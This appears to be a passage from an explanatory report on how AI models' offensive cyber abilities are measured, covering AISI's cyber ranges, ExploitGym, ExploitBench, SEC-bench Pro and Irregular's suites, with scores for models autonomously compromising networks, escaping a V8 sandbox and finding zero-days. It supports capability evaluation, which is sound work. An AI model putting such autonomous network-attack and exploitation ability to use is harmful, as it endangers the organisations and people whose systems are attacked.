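GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault in the test infrastructure, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

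Chance affects these results much less than those from The Last Ones. By the same calculation as before, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% on this network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fit within the budget for The Last Ones.

News coverage focused mostly on the fastest run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

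AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and some reports compare this with the five hours. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would need. The five hours also cannot be compared with the 20 hours for The Last Ones, because the first is an agent's working time and the second is an estimate of a person's. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference precisely.

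Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The range completely separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but both Astra models succeeded every time, so only time and cost could show which of them was better. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about two fifths as much. The range was already saturated for these two models the first time AISI used it, though AISI regarded the results as support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both.

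### What changes when nobody plants a route

A planted route makes results from a cyber range much easier to interpret. The builders know a solution exists, so a failure shows that the agent missed something. They can also divide the solution into steps, give credit for partial progress, and estimate how long the work would take a person.

The disadvantage is that an agent may finish using familiar techniques if it keeps going and recovers from its mistakes, as Kimi K3 perhaps did in its one complete run of The Last Ones. The agent has to find the planted weaknesses itself, but they are certain to exist and to form a route to the goal.

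In Zero Energy the agent had no such guarantee. It had to find weaknesses that the builders did not know about, work out how to exploit them, and chain the exploits in an order that led to the research systems. A successful run is therefore evidence that the agent can find and exploit vulnerabilities as well as persist at a long task. The test no longer separates these abilities, because a model that lacked any one of them would probably score zero.

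AISI says both Astra models treated the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and interprets it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. That is plausible, but the change of range may partly explain the behaviour. Little original research is necessary in a network with a planted route, so earlier models might have shown more of this behaviour if their ranges had required it.

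Failures are harder to interpret when the network has no planted route. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have known whether the model was too weak or the network had no way in. The Astra models' successes proved that a way in existed. Without a planted route, evaluators also have no list of intended steps for measuring how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

Mistakes in building a simulated network can also change what it tests. In Zero Energy, a configuration error let the agents reach protected internal systems from the start. The agents still had no login details, but AISI considers that they effectively began from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker had already gained a foothold. The results therefore do not show whether either Astra model could have broken in from outside.

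This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether the models could attack a company from the internet. It matters less for what they could do once inside, where The Last Ones begins. AISI plans to test the two situations separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another with an existing foothold. If a model succeeds only from the foothold, its difficulty is getting into the network.

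Real companies also make configuration errors, so the agents arguably found the kind of opening that attackers look for. Zero Energy accepts any route to the goal, whereas ExploitGym excludes exploits that do not use the assigned flaw. Accepting any route makes sense when the question is whether a network can withstand an attack, but the score then depends on how well the builders secured the network as well as on how capable the model is.

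Other choices also made the network easier to attack. AISI had to turn off one group of Windows security features because they did not work well with the range's virtual machines. The systems also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so a company that installed updates promptly would have had at least two more months of fixes.

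Other choices in the test may have held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI thinks better agent software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could have improved the results. AISI therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The models may be capable of more than they showed, even though the network was weaker than its design intended.

"Hardened" means different things in different tests. Irregular, whose evaluation of GPT-6 Astra also includes multi-stage scenarios, reports that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's results, because they used different targets and Zero Energy had the gaps described above.

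### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and an agent is not penalized for setting off security alerts. It can try an approach that would attract attention, fail, and try again as often as its budget allows. In a company with a security team, the first failed attempt might lead someone to disconnect the machine the agent was using.

For this reason, AISI limited its April conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks that an attacker has already entered. It could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon become too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and staff or systems that respond during an attack.

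Zero Energy runs automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system watches for intrusions or responds to them. The Astra models got past the automated controls in this network, but the exercise did not test whether they could avoid the attention of a security team or keep their access after someone noticed them.

GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days and GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted more than half a day, but these times may not show how long defenders would have to respond. The tests gave the models no reason to be discreet, so the amount of noise they made is a poor guide to how much they would make if they had to avoid detection. A model trying to avoid alerts might work more slowly, choose different routes or fail altogether.

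Zero Energy is also smaller than most real networks and has no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. Many attacks exploit people or forgotten machines, so their absence removes some ways in, but a smaller network is easier to search. It is therefore unclear whether a typical company would be easier or harder for the same models to attack.

One way to measure the effect of defenders is to run the same network with and without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* includes a condition without defenders, in which the session that ended with the agent controlling 11 machines took 4 hours and 11 minutes. If an agent takes longer or captures fewer machines when a defender is present, the difference is an estimate of how much the defence achieved.

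## How is exploitation of a given vulnerability measured?

When GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, its score could not show whether the model had found no weakness or had found one it could not exploit. In exploitation benchmarks, evaluators largely remove this ambiguity by giving the agent a particular vulnerability at the start and asking for a working exploit for it.

The vulnerabilities come from real software, and the maintainers have usually fixed them already. For each one, evaluators rebuild the unfixed version of the program inside a *container*, an isolated software environment that starts in the same state every time. The agent gets the source code, a copy of the program and some information about the flaw. It can modify its copy and crash it any number of times. An attack counts only if it also works on a separate copy that the agent cannot modify, because otherwise the agent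 could succeed by weakening the target.

### Tests that stop at a crash

CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro also use known flaws in real software, but an agent only has to trigger the right flaw to succeed. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that the description CyberGym normally gives agents can name the faulty function, which someone looking for bugs in practice would not know.

SEC-bench Pro gives its agents less help. Evaluators tell them which part of the source code to examine, what class of flaw to look for and what kind of error it should cause, but not where in that code the flaw is or which input triggers it. Each agent has 90 minutes and must work from the code, because the instructions forbid automated testing with random inputs. The task is somewhere between discovery and reproduction, because the agent has to find the flaw but knows that there is one.

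The benchmark contains 344 flaws, 207 in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox and 137 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To check that a crash comes from the intended flaw, the grading software runs the agent's input on the vulnerable version, the version with that flaw repaired, and the latest version. A language model then judges the results. CyberGym's check uses only the first two versions, which Lee and colleagues found can reject valid inputs, for example when the repaired version still crashes because of a closely related flaw. The best agent they tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, triggered 201 of the 344 flaws, or 58%.

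The same model does much worse when a test requires more than a crash. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives June 2026 scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work.

| Benchmark | What the agent must produce | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | An input that triggers a described flaw | 81.8% | 85.6% |
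| SEC-bench Pro | An input that triggers a flaw of a stated type | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | A working exploit, starting from a triggering input | 25.95% | 39.5% |

SEC-bench Pro has grown since its first version, which may be why GPT-5.5's score here differs from the 58% above.

Harder software is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop from 82% to 26%, though it could be part of the reason because the benchmarks contain different flaws. ExploitGym's largest group of flaws comes mainly from CyberGym's collection, and GPT-5.5 exploited only 14% of that group in the first published tests.

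Specialisation also made more difference on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored almost 14 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, compared with about 4 points higher on CyberGym. CyberGym scores had little room left to improve, so a large gain in exploitation skill could have raised them only slightly.

### How ExploitGym works

ExploitGym appeared in May 2026 with 898 flaws in three kinds of software. Of these, 520 are in *userspace* programs, which run outside the operating system's core. These programs come from 161 projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 flaws are in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 are in the Linux kernel.

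Wang and colleagues built exploitation tasks from a collection of crashes. The userspace programs in CyberGym contain error detectors that stop the program at the first memory fault. This makes a crash easy to confirm but also prevents an attack from going further, so the researchers rebuilt every program without the detectors. For V8, they collected 403 candidate flaws and kept the 185 that passed their checks. Some of the kernel flaws came with complete exploits, which they reduced to inputs that only trigger the flaw.

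An agent gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, along with the source code, the build instructions, the resulting program and the settings used to run it. Evaluators can include or withhold each piece of information about the flaw separately.

Wang and colleagues made *unauthorised code execution* the goal because it is one of the most serious results an attack can have. Someone who can run their own code on a machine can often steal its secrets or use its computing power. In the main tests, each agent had one attempt at each flaw, with a two-hour limit.

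An attempt has to pass two checks. The agent must first submit a flag, which the target generates and stores where the agent can't normally access it. A second AI agent then confirms that the exploit relied on the assigned flaw and did not copy a known public exploit.

The second check depends on a model's judgement, so two of the researchers compared model verdicts with their own on 58 attempts. The GPT-5.5 judge's verdicts matched theirs on all 58, while the Claude Opus 4.6 judge's matched on 56 and wrongly accepted two exploits of unrelated flaws. For most models in the study, both judges scored each attempt that captured a flag, and people resolved disagreements. Only the Claude judge scored attempts by Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6.

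The Claude judge could have inflated Mythos Preview's score slightly, because it wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attempts that the researchers had rejected. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistaken, and it would still be well ahead of GPT-5.5.

### ExploitGym's first results

The first results come from runs with deployment safeguards off and with standard defences in the target software also off.

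| Model | Flaws exploited | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% |

The scores vary widely, even though several of these models do well on older security benchmarks. GPT-5.5 exploited more than twice as many flaws as GPT-5.4, and Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many as Opus 4.6.

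Some of the low scores may have causes other than a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but exploited fewer than half as many flaws. It often concluded early that a flaw could not be exploited, and its average attempt lasted 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, and ExploitGym counts refusals as failures. Switching off a developer's filters does not remove a model's trained tendency to refuse.

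A share of 17.5% is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the flaws can be exploited. Many came from automated testing, which can find crashes that are of no use to an attacker. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, so they cannot remove the impossible ones. The models in their study, including two that also had longer runs, exploited 239 different flaws between them, so at least that many are exploitable. Mythos Preview's 157 successes could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 66% of the exploitable flaws.

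### Later ExploitGym scores

Models have improved considerably since May. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, OpenAI had reported 48.5% for a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

The test conditions had also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a revised ExploitGym with 869 flaws. The environment stayed offline during each run, and OpenAI limited tokens but not time. On this version, 42.4% is about 368 flaws, so considerably more are known to be exploitable than in May.

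Comparing results from different reports is risky. The model tested under the name GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in the May study and 25.95%, almost double, in the June figures. If a change in test conditions can cause a gap that large, it may also explain some of the difference between Mythos Preview's 17.5% and Astra's 42.4%. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable because OpenAI ran both on the same version of the test with no time limit.

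### How ExploitBench grades partial progress

ExploitGym gives no credit for an incomplete exploit. An agent that gains extensive control over a program's memory but never runs its own code scores the same as one that achieves nothing. ExploitBench, also from May 2026, gives partial credit so that evaluators can see where agents get stuck.

It covers far fewer flaws, all 41 of them in V8. Professionals are paid to exploit such flaws. Under a Google bounty programme, the first researcher to submit a working exploit for any one of them against a version of V8 in current use can earn 10,000 dollars. Lee and Brumley left V8's normal defences on, including its *sandbox*, a barrier meant to confine damage to one region of memory.

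The 16 capabilities fall into five tiers, with tier 5 the lowest. For four of the models, this table gives the number of flaws on which each model showed at least one capability in a given tier.

| Tier | Capabilities | What the agent has done | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | 3 | Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
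| 3 | 4 | Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Gained access to information or memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Taken over the program's execution | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If Lee and Brumley had counted only code execution, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 would have scored zero. GPT-5.5's one success in tier 1 was redirecting the program, the step just before running code. The tiers show that Kimi K2.6 could trigger flaws but do nothing further with them, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro often gained some control but got no further than the sandbox. The sandbox was also the main obstacle for Mythos Preview, which escaped it on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had gained control inside. On 18 of those 21, it then ran code.

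Tier 5 says little about any of the models, because the patch shows agents which lines of code to reach.

A program checks each capability, so no model has to judge whether an exploit worked. To test whether an agent can read protected memory, for example, the program places a random number there and checks whether the agent's code returns it. It repeats the test three times with new values and gives credit only if the exploit works every time.

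In the standard test, an agent has up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. It makes three attempts at each flaw, and the published result combines the capabilities from all three. Combining attempts is a good way to measure the most a model can do, but it is less useful for measuring reliability. On a typical flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, two of its three attempts succeeded.

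### What does 100% on ExploitBench mean?

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. These percentages include partial credit, so they are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41.

OpenAI scores each vulnerability by combining five attempts. If the model runs its own code in any of them, the score is 100%. Otherwise, the score is the number of different capabilities the model showed, divided by 16. OpenAI then averages the scores for all 41 vulnerabilities. The average can reach 100% only if the model runs its own code at least once for every vulnerability.

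Scores below 100% are harder to interpret because averaging hides some of the detail that partial credit gives about each attempt. If GPT-5.6 Sol had reached all nine capabilities in the three lowest tiers on every flaw it failed to exploit, each of those flaws would count as 56%, and an overall score of 78.5% would mean that it had exploited about 21 of the 41 flaws. If it had only triggered the flaws it failed to exploit, reaching five capabilities on each, the same overall score would mean that it had exploited about 28.

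Astra's perfect score also does not prove that it could exploit all 41 assigned flaws. On at least one task it ran code through a different vulnerability, and OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the result.

### The tests OpenAI retired and adopted

By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using two older security tests because they were saturated. One was its internal set of capture-the-flag tasks. The other was CVE-Bench, which contains 40 serious flaws in web applications. (CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue of known flaws.)

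CVE-Bench already required a real security effect, so counting crashes as successes does not explain its saturation. Lee and Brumley argue that exploiting a web application is essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets the data or does not. Exploiting a browser engine takes a series of steps, each of which gives the attacker more control. They cite a success rate of at most 13% for the best agents in the original CVE-Bench study, so the benchmark went from hard to saturated quickly.

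OpenAI also replaced the VulnLMP evaluation with newer tests and expert assessments. It adopted six automated tests, four public and two internal.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws, with partial credit | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 (internal) | Exploit 20 more recent V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
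| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Trigger 183 flaws in JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 finished programs behave, without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench (internal) | Find and exploit flaws in 22 targets | 45.5% | 4.5% |

Only the first three of these give the model a known flaw and require an exploit. In Sandbox Bench, the model must also find the flaw, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. The targets resemble software in OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI uses the results to decide where to strengthen its defences.

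Some of the replacement tests will soon stop being useful too. Astra saturated ExploitBench before OpenAI published the model's system card, and it solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench tasks when given four attempts at each. ExploitGym is the only one of the four public tests on which models can still improve much.

OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench is harder, but the fall from 100% to 39% overstates how much harder. The 39% is a rate of code execution with no partial credit, and the targets include official releases of Chrome as well as V8 alone. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so a perfect score may not be possible for any model.

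### What the tests leave out

Evaluators choose the target, which an attacker would have to do for themselves. An attacker with a list of known flaws would try the promising ones first and abandon any that led nowhere. ExploitGym counts abandoning the assigned flaw as failure, even if the agent switches to an easier one in the same program. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can understate what an agent would achieve if free to choose.

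The agent also does not have to discover the flaw, which makes the task easier than a complete attack. Some evaluators therefore also run tests that include discovery. In Irregular's FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated Easy and 39% of those rated Hard, but none of those rated Elite. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without telling it about any flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both and built working exploits for them.

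A benchmark exploit succeeds once it passes the grader's checks. A real attacker would then need to make use of the access, avoid security software and keep control of the machine. The exploit might also have to work on a computer whose exact software version the attacker does not know. Lee and Brumley exclude all of this from ExploitBench and warn against reading its scores as success rates for real attacks. V8 is only one part of Chrome, so running code in a test copy of V8 does not amount to taking over a computer through its browser.

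ExploitGym has no tasks on Windows, iOS or Android. An exploit that let an attacker read private data without running any code would also not count as a success, although it would be serious in practice.

These omissions matter less to a security team that already has a list of flaws and has to decide which to fix first. The team needs to find out how much damage each flaw could do. Lee and Brumley suggest that if an agent can turn a bug report into code execution, the team should prioritize that flaw.

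## Why can a model do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other?

In September 2026 Irregular published results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on all three of its test suites. These results are easier to compare than most, because results for different kinds of test usually come from different evaluators.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
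| Atomic Challenges, vulnerability research and exploitation | Solve one short problem | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, network attack simulation | Solve one short problem | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Avoid detection by security tools | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a whole operation | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Reach a goal on a real system with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

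Sol scored close to the maximum on short exploitation tasks but failed almost three quarters of its attempts at long scenarios. Astra did better on both and narrowed the gap, but it was no better than Sol at evasion.

Some of these scores vary between assessments. In an earlier assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol scored 91% on short exploitation tasks, 56% on evasion and 28% on the scenarios. Sol is unlikely to have become worse at exploitation between the two assessments, so a difference of five or six points on the short tasks probably comes from chance or changes in the test setup. Astra's 32-point lead on the scenarios is much too large to explain this way.

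Sol's FrontierCyber score also changed, from 19 of 197 challenges to 34 of 226. The targets are current software and devices. Irregular's post *FrontierCyber*, which introduced the suite, explains that a challenge can become easier once somebody publishes a relevant flaw. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time.

The evasion result is odder than the averages suggest. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two categories, so both unsolved tasks must be evasion tasks. Sol, an older model, solved all 22 at least once in the earlier assessment. If the tasks stayed the same, Astra failed every attempt at two evasion tasks that Sol had solved at least once.

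FrontierCyber's difficulty ratings also did a poor job of predicting what the models could solve.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigns these ratings before any model attempts a challenge, based on features such as the system's complexity, how closely researchers have already examined the code, and how many steps an attack is likely to need. Astra nevertheless solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Chance could explain this nine-point difference, because its margin of error would be more than 12 points even if all 219 challenges below Elite were Medium or Hard. But Sol's results were almost the same in all three lower bands, which suggests that challenges that look difficult to an analyst are not always difficult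 for a model.

### Comparing gaps on different scales

Which suite Astra improved on most depends on how improvement is measured. Irregular names FrontierCyber, where the number of solved challenges rose 2.5-fold, compared with 2.2-fold for the average scenario score. In percentage points, the scenario score rose more, by 32 compared with 23 for FrontierCyber. Measured by the share of Sol's failures that Astra eliminated, the improvement was largest on the short exploitation tasks, because Astra failed none of them.

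The same problem affects a more striking contrast, between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, AISI found that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues counted 15 successes for Opus 4.6 and 157 for Mythos Preview. These results don't establish that Mythos Preview was slightly better at long operations and ten times better at exploitation.

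That conclusion doesn't follow. The Last Ones has only 32 steps, so no model could have more than doubled Opus 4.6's average. ExploitGym has 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved very few of them, so another model could solve many times as many. The small number of successes also makes the ratio sensitive to small changes. Five more successes for Opus 4.6 would have lowered it from 10 to 8, and five fewer would have raised it to 16.

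The Last Ones also gives credit for partial progress, while ExploitGym gives none. Suppose, for illustration, that every exploit requires ten stages and that a model has the same chance of completing each one. A chance of about 66% per stage would produce Opus 4.6's score of 1.7%, and a chance of about 84% would produce Mythos Preview's score of 17.5%. A modest difference in skill at each stage can lead to a tenfold difference in finished exploits.

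If AISI had reported only complete runs, the contrast between the two tests would have been reversed, because Opus 4.6 never finished a run and the ratio of Mythos Preview's score to its score would be infinite. We can safely conclude that Mythos Preview was better on both tests, but we can't tell from the raw scores which test it had the larger advantage on.

### Errors that add up and steps that block

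Differences in scale explain some of the unevenness, but long tasks are also harder because they offer more opportunities to fail. Two agents with success rates of 98% and 95% per step would both look nearly perfect if an evaluator tested the steps one at a time. Over 32 independent steps, as in the earlier calculation for The Last Ones, they would complete the whole task 52% and 19% of the time.

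Recovery from errors makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the 95% agent notices each failure and tries the step once more, and that the second attempt is independent of the first. It now fails a step only if both attempts fail, so its chance of finishing is

$$(1-0.05^2)^{32}\approx 0.92$$

Allowing one retry per step raises the completion rate from 19% to 92%, far more than raising the first-attempt success rate on each step from 95% to 98% would. This may be why models improve suddenly on long tasks once they learn to check their own work.

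A second attempt is rarely independent of the first. An agent that fails because a command timed out may well succeed next time, but one that fails because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail again. If half of the 5% failure rate comes from failures that retrying can't fix, even unlimited retries raise completion only to about 44%.

The assumption that all steps are equally hard is no safer, because an agent that is almost perfect on 31 steps and weak on one could have the same completion rate as an agent that is fairly reliable on every step.

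| Chance of completing each step | Finishes with one attempt per step | Finishes with one independent retry |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on all 32 steps | 19% | 92% |
| 99.9% on 31 steps, 20% on one | 19% | 36% |

The two agents have the same score, but the first would improve greatly if it recovered from errors better, while the second needs to learn one particular skill. Evaluators can tell them apart by recording where runs stop. An evenly reliable agent would fail at different points across the task, while a blocked agent would fail repeatedly at the same point, as Mythos Preview did when it first attempted Cooling Tower and got stuck in the office network.

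Irregular makes the hardest step the main influence on its difficulty score for a scenario. Its formula, SOLVE+, is

$$\text{score}=\frac{o}{5}+\ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s_i}-(n-1)\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the difficulty of step $i$ for a human, $n$ is the number of steps, and $o$ is a rating for planning and coordination. Both kinds of rating normally run from 0 to 10. Leaving planning aside, 32 steps rated 3 would together score 6.4. Replacing one of them with a step rated 8 gives a total of 8.2, so the other 31 steps add only 0.2 to the hardest one. Planning can add up to two points. The formula describes difficulty for people, and an agent that makes frequent small mistakes may find a long series of easy steps much harder than this score implies.

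Compounding also occurs within tests of exploitation. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and exploit flaws in real web applications, given only each application's address. They recorded how many interactions it took to get from the starting page to each flaw. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away but only 11% of those six away. This drop is consistent with each additional interaction reducing the chance of success by about a quarter, although the deeper flaws may also have been harder in other ways.

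### Do chained flaws defeat models that can exploit single ones?

The cleanest way to measure the effect of length would be to test a model on several flaws separately and then in sequence. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *RangeFactory*. They automatically assembled 1,148 simulated networks from known vulnerabilities. Each network has three layers with one vulnerable machine in each, and an agent must compromise each layer to reach the next.

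Each of four models had one attempt at each network under each test condition, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. In the condition below, the models were told which services to attack and which known flaws those services had, but were given no ready-made exploits. The last column shows the calculated rate at which a model would finish if it had the same chance of success on every layer and the layers were independent.

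| Model | Passed first layer | Passed all three | Finished, of runs that passed the first | Expected to pass all three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 9% |

Between a quarter and almost half of the runs that got into the network failed later. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a gap between gaining a first foothold and sustaining an attack. However, they did not test these models on the second and third flaws in isolation. A run could have failed at a deeper layer because that layer's flaw was harder to exploit, because working through a compromised machine was harder, or because the agent ran out of time.

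The results are also much better than they would be if each layer were an independent attempt with the same success rate as the first. Kimi-K3 passed the first layer 74% of the time and then passed each later layer about 87% of the time. Successes evidently cluster, perhaps because some networks suit a particular model or because a run that begins well tends to continue well. The later flaws may also be easier. Multiplying a model's first-step success rate by itself can therefore badly underestimate how often it completes a long operation.

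### Short tests fill up first

Timing explains part of Sol's uneven profile. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models scored near zero on the firm's hardest short tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Another early Irregular post, *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, says that some then-recent models had mostly saturated the firm's short tasks, while no model it had tested had solved any of its scenarios. By September 2026, Astra was completing the scenarios 59% of the time.

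A model tested when the best models could do the short tasks but not yet the long ones would have looked excellent at short tasks and very poor at long ones. The contrast was real, but it depended on when each suite came within reach of the best models, and later models improved on the long tasks too.

Saturation also hides differences in ability at the top of the scale. Astra scored 100% on short exploitation tasks but failed 140 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, many of which require a new exploit, so exploitation remains difficult as well as long operations. Irregular reached a similar conclusion about Sol, which could perform very difficult individual tasks but had clear limitations against hardened targets and in coordinating an operation.

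### Knowledge and persistence

Exploitation often depends on specialist knowledge. Human researchers may spend years on one type of target, such as browsers or operating systems, and models' skill also varies by type of target. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues found that Mythos Preview produced more exploits than GPT-5.5 for ordinary programs (107 to 71) and Chrome's JavaScript engine (38 to 27), but fewer for the Linux kernel (12 to 22).

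Chance may explain some of that reversal, because the numbers are small and each model had one attempt per flaw. But there are good reasons to think that exploiting the kernel requires skills of its own. Other programs constantly change the contents of the kernel's memory, many flaws depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control, and a crash gives the agent little information about what went wrong.

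Persistence matters in both kinds of test. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to give up early in ExploitGym and produced 7 exploits, while GPT-5.4 produced 54. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a smaller gap on AISI's expert-level security puzzles, where Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. The gap in ExploitGym might have been smaller if Opus 4.7 had kept trying, so its low score there is weak evidence about how much it knows. Jiang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-5.6-Luna, which used 86 tool calls in a typical run while the other three models used around 140 or 150.

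Specialist knowledge matters in long tests too. McFadyen and colleagues describe The Last Ones as combining exploitation with stealing login details, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs behave. A model that lacked any one of these skills could stall no matter how long it kept trying.

But some failures seem specific to long operations. Liu and colleagues also tested agents on eight simulated company networks and found that they wasted much of their effort on machines with no exploitable weakness. After breaking into a server, agents often failed to search it properly for information that would have let them continue. Better exploits would not have fixed either problem. Irregular's scenarios include other kinds of obstacles, such as simulated employees who may become suspicious of the agent's messages.

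### One ability or two?

A simpler explanation might be that there is one general ability, better models have more of it, and a model's results look uneven only because some tests are harder than others. Sol's 85% and 27% would then be like one student's marks on an easy exam and a hard exam.

If there is only one ability, models should rank in the same order on every test, apart from chance. Neither uneven scores nor uneven gaps between models can refute this view. We would expect uneven scores if it were true, and the gaps vary because a test separates models best when it is neither too easy nor too hard for them.

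Liu and colleagues provide a fairly good check. They ran six systems three times each on web exploitation and on *post-exploitation* (extending an attack through a network after the first break-in). These are the average success rates.

| Model | Web exploitation | Post-exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
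| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns except for one tie, but the gaps between them are very different. GPT-5.5 is barely ahead of Opus 4.7 on web exploitation and twice as successful on post-exploitation. The post-exploitation comparison excludes 12 attempts in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue.

The web exploitation and post-exploitation tests ranked the systems much more similarly when scores were averaged over three runs. The rank correlation between the two tests, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.99 for the three-run averages but about 0.6 for single runs. In the single-run results, Opus 4.7 came second on web exploitation but joint fourth on post-exploitation. An evaluator who ran each system only once might have concluded, largely because of noise, that these were separate abilities.

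Jiang and colleagues' four models also ranked in the same order at the first and last layers, and they kept that order when they had less information about the targets. In exploitation tests, the models largely succeed on the same flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 91 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited, compared with about 21 expected if their successes were unrelated.

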